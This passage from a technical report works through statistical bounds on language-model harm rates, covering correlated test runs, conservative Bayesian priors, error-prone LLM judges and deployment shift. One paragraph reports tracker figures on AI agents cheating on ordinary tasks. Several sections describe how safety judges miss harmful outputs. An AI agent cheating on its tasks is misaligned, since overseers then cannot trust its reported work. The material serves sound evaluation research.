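A floor on the failure rate can refute a guarantee but can't support one. If a developer had claimed that this Llama model gives a harmful answer to the bank-robbery prompt less than once in a million times, the floor of 1.3 in a million would refute the claim by the judge's standard of harm. The prompt's floor multiplied by its share of all requests gives a floor on the overall failure rate. If one request in 10,000 were the bank-robbery prompt, the overall failure rate would be at least about 1.3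 in 10 billion. These weighted floors add up across different prompts, so a search over many prompts would give a higher overall floor, and Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method in that direction.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound assumes that the tests are independent. But developers often run each prompt several times and write many prompts from the same template. A model that fails one of these related tests is more likely to fail the others.

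In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then another 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the first round and 7.54% in the second. Only 1,554 prompts, about 27%, produced at least one unsafe response in the 150 runs, whereas nearly all of them would have if every prompt had carried the same 7.5% risk. Failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts, so rerunning the same prompt usually gave the tester little new information.

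Five clean runs didn't show that a prompt was safe. Of the 4,923 prompts that were clean for Qwen in the short round, 16% produced an unsafe response in the long one. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, 3.8% did. The failures also clustered by subject. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked Qwen's clean prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, and the top tenth contained 2.4 times as many prompts that failed in the long round as a random tenth would. Different prompts on the same subject are therefore not fully independent tests.

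Suppose a developer runs a model 40 times in each of 25 scenarios and sees no failures. If the 1,000 runs were independent, they would support a failure rate of at most 0.3%. But the model might always fail in some scenarios and never in others. In that case, repeat runs of a scenario add no information, so the developer effectively has 25 tests. Putting n = 25 into the formula gives a bound of 11%.

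The 11% bound holds however the runs within a scenario depend on one another, as long as the scenarios are a random sample. The chance that a randomly chosen scenario is clean in all its runs is at most 1 − p, the chance that its first run is clean. So the chance of 25 clean scenarios is at most (1 − p)^25. This limit is sharp, because a model that always fails in a share p of scenarios and never fails in the rest reaches it exactly. To get below 11%, the developer needs more scenarios or an assumption about how strongly the runs within each one are related.

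Survey statisticians express that assumption as an intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if the runs in a scenario are independent and 1 if they always agree. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each cluster. With 25 runs per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is less than a third of the number of tests. For 40 runs in each of 25 scenarios, the correction gives the following bounds.

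| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 719 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 204 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 49 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 25 | 11% |

The middle rows are approximations, since the design effect is a formula for variances and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes putting the reduced number into a binomial calculation as a heuristic. They still show that the conclusion is fragile, because the tests stop supporting a failure rate of at most 1% once ρ exceeds about 0.06. The developer can't estimate ρ from tests with no failures, because 1,000 identical outcomes don't show whether a failure in one run would have come with failures in the others. The developer has to estimate ρ from tests in which a similar model did fail, or treat it as a sensitivity parameter.

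Clustered standard errors, the usual remedy in AI evaluation, don't solve this problem. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break EU law, using 600 requests that its makers wrote by varying 60 originals. Its clustered standard errors take the ordinary variance and add a term for each pair of requests from the same original, which is larger if their scores deviate from the average in the same direction. That is sensible when there are plenty of failures, but with none, every deviation is zero and so is the standard error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) adds that these standard errors tend to be too small with few clusters. Small-sample corrections help, but they still rely on the clusters that happen to be in the sample.

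Published results don't always include the information a reader needs to make any correction. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. For one of the four, this happened in about half of the sampled responses. Readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the count of prompts, even though responses are what users receive.

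Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the same structure as the 25-scenario example. It reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has an average of 0.8%, so it cheated in at least one scenario. If it cheated in only one, the argument above gives a bound of about 18% on the cheating rate over all scenarios of this kind, compared with 11% if it had cheated in none. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios share 11 environments. If an agent's behavior depended mainly on the environment, the bound would be 24% even if the agent had cheated in none of the 11.

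Such bounds also require the scenarios to be a random sample of the tasks in the claim, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios rather than sampling them. Two agents can still be compared on the same 25 scenarios. However, the 0.8% figure applies only to those scenarios, and a developer would need much more argument to use it in a guarantee about users' tasks.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

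Three million independent tests are expensive, and a developer usually knows something about a model before testing it. A Bayesian calculation can use that knowledge as a prior distribution over the possible failure rates. However, the prior gives a probability to every range of rates, and nobody has evidence for all of those probabilities. If the tests produce no failures, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that the developer chose for mathematical convenience. These details hardly matter when there are many failures, because the data then outweigh the prior.

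Software-reliability researchers introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011. The developer specifies only a few facts about the prior. Of all the prior distributions that fit those facts, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The main fact specified there is a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε (unrelated to the ε in Bengio and colleagues' theorem). The claim is that the failure rate is no higher than a less demanding limit, b.

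A model with failure rate x passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − x)^n, which falls as x rises. Averaging this probability over the prior gives the overall probability of passing every test. After the model passes, the developer's confidence that its failure rate is at most b equals the share of that average contributed by rates of at most b. The worst prior minimizes this share by putting its weight on the acceptable rates that make passing least likely and the unacceptable rates that make it most likely.

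The developer has committed a probability of θ to rates between 0 and ε. Within that range ε explains the clean tests worst, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. The other 1 − θ could go anywhere above ε. Placing any of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it just above b, where the model is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing. The confidence that the failure rate is at most b is then

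θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

No other prior that fits the stated fact gives lower confidence. For a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on θ.

| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

Clopper and Pearson's method needs about 3,000 tests without a failure for the same limit, so the conservative method needs fewer only if θ is above about 0.56. The meaning of 95% confidence also differs between the methods. For Clopper and Pearson, it means that an unacceptable model would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. In the Bayesian calculation, it means that there is at least a 95% probability that the model is acceptable, given what the developer believed before testing.

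The last row shows how much the result depends on θ. A developer who is already 95% sure that the goal is met needs no tests to be 95% sure of a weaker claim. With 1,000 clean tests, the 95% conclusion holds only if θ is at least about 0.89. Very low limits still require many tests. With a goal of one in 10 million and a limit of one in a million, the number of tests rises from 830 to 830,000, even with θ at 0.9.

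Zhao and colleagues give similar figures for cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, and an earlier RAND Corporation study found that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if the prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. No amount of driving would support a limit lower than the engineering goal, because the developer has given no reason to think the car is better than that.

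One suggestion is to base θ on how often similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to meet their goals. That could work for a nuclear plant's shutdown system or a simple backup controller that stops a car. It is less clear what a language-model developer would use. Each new model differs from previous ones in ways that may affect its failures, and nobody has measured most of the previous models' failure rates down to one in a million.

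A single failure makes the worst prior much worse, because the prior moves the probability θ from the engineering goal to the lowest rate that the developer considers feasible, where a failure is least likely. Zhao and colleagues set that minimum at one death per million billion miles, because tires and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death raised the required test distance to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. If the minimum were zero, one failure would permanently reduce the conservative confidence to zero, because a failure rules out a rate of zero. For a language model, the floor from a generation tree could supply a minimum above zero.

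The worst prior also changes with the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) bounds the probability that software will handle its next m requests without failure. The worst prior for that claim differs from the one for a claim about the failure rate, because the most damaging rate is low enough to have passed the tests but high enough to cause failures later. A developer who works out the worst prior for a claim per response and reuses it for a whole deployment will get a bound that may be more optimistic than the worst case for the deployment, and can't be more pessimistic.

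### How clean tests can lower confidence

The calculation so far assumes independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the outcome of each test can depend on the one before it. The failure rate is still x, but after a failure the chance of another is λ (lambda). The tests are independent if λ equals x and positively correlated if λ is higher, in which case both failures and successes come in bursts. The developer states a prior probability φ (phi) that the tests are positively correlated.

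In the extreme case, λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the first. A model with a failure rate of b then passes any number of tests with probability 1 − b, so a million passes are no stronger evidence of a low failure rate than one. A broken test can produce this pattern, even if it seems unlikely to come from the model itself. For example, the recording software may miss failures, or every test request may come from a topic the model handles well.

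The worst prior puts all of φ on this extreme case, with the failure rate just above b. Salako and Zhao also allow for negative correlation, but it makes almost no difference when there are no failures. Leaving it out, and assuming that φ is at most 1 − θ, the confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)].

Unless ε is zero, the last term in the denominator doesn't shrink as n grows, while the term for an acceptable model does. The table uses the same limit of 1 in 1,000, with θ = 0.9 and a 1% doubt about independence.

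| Clean tests | No doubt, ε = 1 in 10,000 | 1% doubt, ε = 1 in 10,000 | 1% doubt, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 98.9% |

With a 1% initial doubt about whether the test works and a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, confidence that the model meets the target rises as it passes more tests, peaks at about 4,500, and then falls sharply. A model that fails once in 10,000 times should fail about five times in 50,000 tests. If it hasn't failed at all, a broken test becomes the better explanation, despite its low initial probability.

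Salako and Zhao show that this eventually happens whenever the developer gives positive correlation a nonzero prior probability and rules out a model that never fails. If the developer allows for such a model (ε = 0), confidence never falls and levels off at θ/[θ + (1 − b)φ], because a perfect model and a broken test explain endless clean results equally or almost equally well. Setting ε = 0 might be justified for a shutdown system simple enough to be free of faults, but almost certainly not for a language model that samples its words at random, as the floors from the generation tree suggest.

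A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 with 99% confidence if the tests are certain to be independent. A prior probability of 0.35% that the tests are positively correlated raises that bound to 1 in 10. Assuming independence isn't always so misleading, and Salako and Zhao cite earlier work with a similar model, using classical statistics, in which a modest positive correlation hardly changed the bounds. Their own bound rises so much because they allow the correlation to be perfect.

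Surprisingly, a few failures can help, because a mix of passes and failures rules out the case that limited confidence, in which every outcome copies the first. Further clean tests can then raise confidence toward 100%, though the failures mean many more are needed. This works only if the prior doubt about independence is small enough. If the failures are isolated and φ is at least θ, the conservative confidence stays at zero however many clean tests follow.

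The collapse comes from a worst-case prior that gives no weight to any acceptable rate better than the goal, so it is not a good reason to stop at 4,500 tests to protect the 98.1%. Few developers would believe that prior, and one who could justify some probability for rates below, say, one in a million could add it as another fact and postpone the collapse for a long time. The better response to a suspiciously clean record is to look for evidence that the test isn't broken. A developer could add some outputs already known to be harmful to the batch and check that the software records them as failures, or run a weaker model that ought to fail on the same requests.

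The model of correlation is also simple. Each outcome depends directly only on the one before it, and the strength of that dependence never changes. This may suit a car driving into a storm, where one mistake makes the next more likely. It suits 40 runs in each of 25 scenarios less well, because those runs are related through their shared scenario, whatever order the developer runs them in.

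## When the judge of harm makes mistakes

Bounds computed from counts of failures assume that every label is correct. Few developers can pay people to read a million outputs, so in most large evaluations a language model does the labeling. Its detection rate is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags. If p is the failure rate and w is the share of all outputs that the judge flags, then

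w = p × (detection rate) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate).

The developer observes only w, the flagged share. A share of 5% could come from a perfect judge and a failure rate of 5%, or from a judge that flags one output in 20 at random and a model that does harm half the time.

### Judges that agree

Chen and colleagues prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that adding more judges does not narrow down the failure rate without outside information about how accurate the judges are. Take any pattern of votes, such as "all ten judges flag the output". If p is the failure rate, the share of outputs with that pattern is p times its share among harmful outputs plus (1 − p) times its share among harmless ones. Without information about accuracy, we can't rule out that every pattern is equally common in both groups. In that case the equation holds for every p from 0 to 1, so the votes fit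 any failure rate.

For example, ten judges might all flag outputs that contain the word "bomb" and pass everything else, so they would agree on every output. But if the word is as common in harmless outputs as in harmful ones, their agreement gives no information about which outputs are harmful.

The judges' flags narrow the range of possible harm rates only if we assume a minimum difference between how often harmful and harmless outputs are flagged. Assuming that harmful outputs are flagged at least as often seems reasonable but doesn't help, because the two rates could be equal. Assuming that they are flagged strictly more often doesn't help either, because the difference could be arbitrarily small. More data can't replace the assumption of a minimum difference. Any method that always reports an interval, and whose 95% intervals are valid whatever the judges' errors, must report 0% to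 100% at least 90% of the time.

Since 1979, statisticians have usually avoided this problem by assuming that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. Chen and colleagues drop the assumption because language models share training data and methods, and measurements support their decision. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges pick the better of two responses on 1,133 pairs with known answers. The judges were built from five open-weight models, with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, according to the design-effect formula used for repeated test runs.

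More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern on a medical benchmark. Where another automated judge had been confidently wrong, three language models repeated its wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected by chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four safety judges and found that, on some kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

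Hossain and colleagues needed correct answers to measure these correlations. A developer with such answers can also measure each judge's detection and false-alarm rates, which do bound the failure rate.

### Bounds from a judge's error rates

Suppose labeled examples show that a judge flags at least a share a of harmful outputs and passes at least a share b of harmless ones, so that its false-alarm rate is at most 1 − b. The harmful outputs that it flags make up at least a × p of all outputs. They can't outnumber the flagged outputs, so p is at most w/a. For the lower limit, the flagged outputs include at most all the harmful ones (p) and a share 1 − b of the harmless ones. So w is at most p + (1 − p)(1 − b), and rearranging gives

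(w + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ w/a.

With w = 5%, a = 0.8 and b = 0.97, the failure rate is between 2.1% and 6.3%. Chen and colleagues show that this range is sharp. The failure rate is 2.1% if the judge catches every harmful output and flags 3% of harmless ones, and 6.3% if it catches exactly 80% of harmful outputs and flags no harmless ones.

The classical correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, treats both rates as exactly known. Solving for p in the equation for w then gives p = (w + b − 1)/(a + b − 1), which is 0.02/0.77, or 2.6%. The data are the same as before, so the correction gives a single number only because it treats the minimum value of each rate as its exact value.

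| What the developer knows about the judge | Failure rate if it flags 5% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% |
| False alarms at most 3% | 2.1% to 100% |
| Detection at least 80% | 0% to 6.3% |
| Both | 2.1% to 6.3% |
| Detection exactly 80%, false alarms exactly 3% | 2.6% |

A safety guarantee needs only the ceiling, w/a, which doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, so a developer who claims a failure rate of at most 10% doesn't have to defend the assumed false-alarm rate of 3%. That claim holds as long as the detection rate is at least 50%, its breakdown point. A claim of at most 6% is more fragile because it requires a detection rate of at least 83%.

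False alarms still raise w, and the ceiling can never be lower than w. A judge that flags 3% of harmless outputs can't give a ceiling of one in a million, however safe the model is. The developer can correct for false alarms by having people reread the flagged outputs. If they confirm that half of the flagged 5% are harmful, the failure rate is between 2.5% and about 3.1% (2.5%/0.8).

Having people reread the outputs a judge flags helps most when harms are very rare. Suppose the judge screens 10 million independent outputs, and people find nothing harmful among those it flags. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3 outputs per million are both harmful and flagged. If the judge detects more than 30% of harmful outputs, the failure rate is then below one in a million. To establish this, people would have to read about 300,000 false alarms.

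The detection rate is also an estimate. If a judge catches 80 of 100 outputs known to be harmful, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is about 72%, which raises the ceiling in the table from 6.3% to 6.9%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the detection rate, because a judge that flags nothing is 98% accurate when 2% of outputs are harmful.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes a real case of this in tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Small judges agreed with a frontier model on nearly 80% of the outputs but reported less than 5% as many successful jailbreaks. If the frontier model was right, the small judges detected fewer than 5% of the successes, and the true rate was more than 20 times the share they flagged. A developer who assumed they detected 80% would have allowed for a true rate only 1.25 times that share.

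### What named judges add

The value of extra judges depends on what the developer records. If one model answers the same question five times in equivalent wordings, the developer only needs to record the number of flags for each output, because the wordings are interchangeable. The distribution of that number across outputs is more informative than its average. Chen and colleagues simulate a case in which 65% of outputs are harmful and 57% of answers are flags. They assume that answers are right at least 70% of the time on average, both for harmful outputs and for harmless ones. Under this assumption, the average number of flags puts the share of harmful outputs between 38% and 81%. The share could be 81% only if the other 19% of outputs drew no flags, but only 12% of outputs drew none. Using the full distribution narrows the range to between 48% and 78%.

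When several models judge outputs, the developer should record which model gave which answer, because some judges are better than others. If each model also answers several wordings of the question, it matters which models agree on the same wording. Suppose at least 90% of outputs are harmful when two trusted models both flag them on at least two of five wordings. If 4% of all outputs meet this condition, the failure rate is at least 3.6%. The total number of flags isn't enough to identify these outputs, because one unreliable model could produce four flags on its own.

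Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses that experts had labeled as toxic or non-toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 each judged every response once. GPT-4 detected 79.5% of the toxic responses, GPT-4 Turbo 66.2% and Claude 2 34.5%, and each wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of the non-toxic ones. The true share of toxic responses was 65%. The cautious rows in the table replace the measured detection rate and the measured share of non-toxic responses passed with their lower confidence limits.

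| Stored votes | Judges' error rates | Range for the toxic share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only | As measured | 34.8% to 73.1% | 38 points |
| Named | As measured | 49.7% to 70.7% | 21 points |
| Count only | Cautious | 30.8% to 78.8% | 48 points |
| Named | Cautious | 46.8% to 74.4% | 28 points |

Keeping track of which model cast each vote nearly halved the width of the range, because it let the analyst rely on GPT-4, the best judge. A count mixes GPT-4's votes with those of Claude 2. The range from the named votes is exactly the range from GPT-4 alone, and adding the full pattern of agreement among the three models didn't narrow it.

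The models also tended to miss the same toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, about 4.5% of the toxic responses would have been missed by all three, but the actual figure was 14.2%. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the counts were available, and these gave a range of 55.4% to 100%, which provides no useful upper bound.

Conditions in this illustration were easier for the method than they would be in most safety testing. Toxic responses were common, so there were 650 examples for estimating detection, while a developer studying a rare harm may have only a handful of real ones. Chen and colleagues also measured the judges' error rates on the same responses whose toxic share they were bounding, although they recommend using separate data.

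### Buying precision with human labels

A developer can avoid assumptions about the judge by having people label a random sample of the outputs. If the human labels are right, the harmful share of that sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, however bad the judge is. The judge's labels on the remaining outputs can reduce the sampling error.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's flagged share and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounts in the human-labeled sample. Say the judge flags 5% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 1,000 others, it flags 50, while people find 26 harmful. The judge overcounts by 2.4 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.6%. A refinement called PPI++ writes the estimate as

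human share + λ × (judge's share in the large set − judge's share in the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method. It also proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the classical correction when the human-labeled outputs are a random subset. For a judge with 80% detection and 3% false alarms, its formulas give the following approximate margins.

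| Method, with 1,000 human labels | 95% margin around 2.6% |
|---|---|
| Classical correction | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.0 points |
| PPI++ (λ of about 0.4) | ±0.8 points |

In this example, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge. Harm is rare, so most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and they add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ does better by giving the judge less weight, but the gain is modest, with 1,000 labels giving an estimate about as precise as 1,450 labels would without the judge.

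Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the classical correction beats using the same human labels for a direct estimate. If a judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, their formula requires about 85% accuracy in the most favorable case, when half the outputs are harmful. A judge with 95% accuracy helps only if more than about 6% of outputs are harmful, and one with 99% accuracy only if more than about 1% are. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

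Even with these methods, supporting a limit of one in a million takes a very large number of human labels. At that rate, a random sample of a few thousand outputs would almost certainly contain no harmful ones, and the developer would have to rely on bounds from clean tests again. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also points out that most of this work assumes earlier results don't influence which items people label. A team that looks at the first results and then sends people more of the suspicious outputs needs a method designed for that kind of sampling.

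### Does calibration carry over?

Because human labels are expensive, developers are tempted to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for each new model. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which tracks toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube over time, examines the stability assumptions behind such estimates. Lee and colleagues show that the classical correction needs stable detection and false-alarm rates, while prediction-powered inference needs the judge to overcount by the same amount in the old and new data. That amount changes with the share of harmful outputs.

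The two corrections can give very different estimates. Suppose people calibrated the judge on an old set in which half the outputs were harmful. With 80% detection and 3% false alarms, it would have flagged 41.5% of that set, an undercount of 8.5 points. If a new model has a flagged share of 5%, adding those 8.5 points gives an estimate of 13.5%. The classical correction gives 2.6%, which is valid as long as the judge has the same detection and false-alarm rates on the new model's outputs as on the old ones.

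That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large. Applying the classical correction with the same error rates for both models widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. PPI++, calibrated separately for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

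The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures judge quality by adding the share of correct answers the judge accepts to the share of incorrect answers it rejects, then subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect grading scores 1. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The classical correction divides by this score, so a small score greatly magnifies any calibration error.

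An analyst could have spotted the problem in biology by comparing the two scores, but similar scores don't prove that sharing a calibration is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference between the judge's scores could have been chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler therefore recommends that anyone publishing model-judged results state whether they are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from the same model. They should also report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals and state which sources of randomness the main interval covers. If the judge is poor or its quality differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favorable result. Chen and colleagues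 add that evaluators should store every named judge's answer to every prompt, because nobody can recover those answers from a vote count later.

Replies from vulnerable models may be the hardest to judge. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) rechecked a tenth of the replies from 12 models and found that the judge agreed least with the new labels on the models that jailbreaks broke most often. The judge's stated confidence did little to predict this disagreement. The most vulnerable models were also small and sometimes incoherent, so vulnerability may not be the cause. Even so, a calibration done on a robust model could overestimate the judge's reliability on a vulnerable one.

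*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. People labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so these cases were unusually hard, and the audit can't measure how many harmful outputs judges miss. Its main finding is that judges overestimate how often attacks succeed, which would make an upper bound on the failure rate too high.

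Missed harms are more dangerous for a guarantee than false alarms, and a judge may miss more of them in some subjects than in others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore break down their judge's error rates by subject and by model in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares how well frontier models resist jailbreaks. Suppose a judge detects 80% of harmful outputs overall, but 90% in cybersecurity and only 65% in biology. If it flagged 5% of a model's outputs on each subject, dividing by the overall detection rate would give a ceiling of 6.3% on the share of harmful outputs in both. Dividing by the separate rates would give 5.6% for cybersecurity and 7.7% for biology. For a new kind of harm with no labeled examples, the developer has no detection rate to divide by and can only report how low that rate could fall before the safety claim failed.

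## When deployment differs from the tests

Even with a perfect judge, tests only bound p, the failure rate on test inputs, but a guarantee for users must bound q, the failure rate in deployment. For the developer whose model passed 1,000 independent tests without a failure, p is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. If users' requests come from the same distribution as the tests, the same bound holds for q.

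Deployment data often differs from test data, even when people try hard to match the two. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Existing models made 50% to 100% more errors on the new sets, as Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues recount in *Robust Validation* (2020). Matching is harder for a chatbot developer, who has no users to sample from before launch.

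### Three ceilings on the deployment rate

A developer can relax the assumption by degrees, for example by assuming nothing about a share δ (delta) of traffic and assuming that the rest fails at the test rate p. If u is the failure rate in the share δ, the overall failure rate is q = (1 − δ)p + δu. Since u can be as high as 1, q is at most (1 − δ)p + δ. This bound has the same form as the one for ungraded outputs, with unfamiliar requests in place of missing labels. If p is 0.3% and δ is 1%, q is at most about 1.3%.

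The developer could instead assume that no kind of input is more than Γ times as common in deployment as in the tests. (Rosenbaum's Γ was a ratio of odds, but this one is a ratio of frequencies.) Suppose kind i makes up a share s of the tests and fails at rate f. The sum of s × f over all kinds is p. In deployment, kind i makes up at most Γs of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is at most Γp. For Γ = 10, the ceiling is 3%. No lower ceiling follows from p and Γ alone, because every failure could come from kinds of input that become exactly Γ times as common.

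A third option limits the overall difference between the two distributions, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each deployment input, take the logarithm of how many times more common it is in deployment than in the tests, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. Sorting all inputs into just two groups, failures and successes, can't increase it. So if the divergence is at most ρ (unrelated to the correlation between repeated runs), then

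q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

The ceiling is the largest q that satisfies this inequality, and a computer can find it by trying values. For ρ = 0.05, the ceiling is 3.3%. It would rise to about 6% if the comparison averaged over test inputs instead of deployment inputs.

| Assumption | Ceiling if p = 0.3% | Ceiling if p is one in a million | Breakdown point for q ≤ 1% if p = 0.3% |
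|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | δ = 0.7% |
| Γ = 10 | 3.0% | 0.001% | Γ = 3.3 |
| ρ = 0.05 | 3.3% | 0.64% | ρ = 0.005 |

The three assumptions look about equally strong when p is 0.3%, but they differ greatly for rare failures. If testing has shown a failure rate of one in a million, a KL limit of 0.05 still allows a deployment rate 6,400 times as high, and an unknown share δ of 1% allows a rate 10,000 times as high. To claim a rate of one in a million for deployment, a developer would have to keep δ below one in a million.

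Only the cap on Γ keeps the ceiling proportional to p, but it is a strong assumption. Any finite Γ rules out kinds of requests that never occur in the test distribution, because they would be infinitely more common in deployment. A developer can allow for both changes by applying Γ to the familiar traffic and assuming the worst about the rest, which gives a ceiling of (1 − δ)Γp + δ, or 4.0% for the values in the table. An attacker who finds one prompt that works and sends it repeatedly could break any of these caps, so deliberate attacks need a different kind of guarantee.

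### What traffic logs can show

After launch, logs provide some information about the shift. Suppose 10% of the test requests were not in English, and the model failed on 2.1% of those and 0.1% of the English ones, so p = 0.3%. In the logs, 40% of real requests are not in English. If the failure rate within each group is the same as in the tests, then q = 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2.1% = 0.9%. Statisticians call this importance weighting. A developer who knew the size of the shift but not the failure rate for each group would have to use one of the ceilings.

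| Description of the same shift | Result for q |
|---|---|
| Reweighting by language group | 0.9% |
| No group more than 4 times as common (Γ = 4) | at most 1.2% |
| KL divergence of 0.31 | at most 11% |
| One third of traffic unknown (δ = 1/3) | at most 34% |

The figure in the last row is so high because it uses none of what the developer knows about the extra requests in other languages. Treating a share of requests as unknown is sensible when they may be unlike any in the tests, but it makes the bound looser than necessary when deployment only changes the proportions of familiar requests.

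Developers can partly estimate all three parameters from logs. For δ, they can count requests in languages, subjects or file formats that the tests never covered. For Γ, they can compare each category's frequency in use with its frequency in the tests, although the highest ratio often comes from a category with very few tests, where the estimate is least reliable. They can't estimate ρ for whole texts because nearly every long request is unique, so they have to use a summary of each text.

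Such estimates are lower bounds, whereas a guarantee needs upper bounds. Dividing the categories more finely can raise the estimates of δ, Γ and ρ but never lower them. If requests in other languages are four times as common as in the tests, chemistry questions in Swahili might be 40 times as common. We can therefore use logs to refute the assumption that Γ is at most 3, but not to confirm that it is at most 10. We also can't tell from logs whether the model now fails more often on the same requests, unless somebody labels the outputs.

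A developer can sometimes reduce the shift by limiting which requests the service accepts. For example, refusing requests in untested languages removes that source of untested inputs, as long as the language detector works, but people then can't use the service in those languages.

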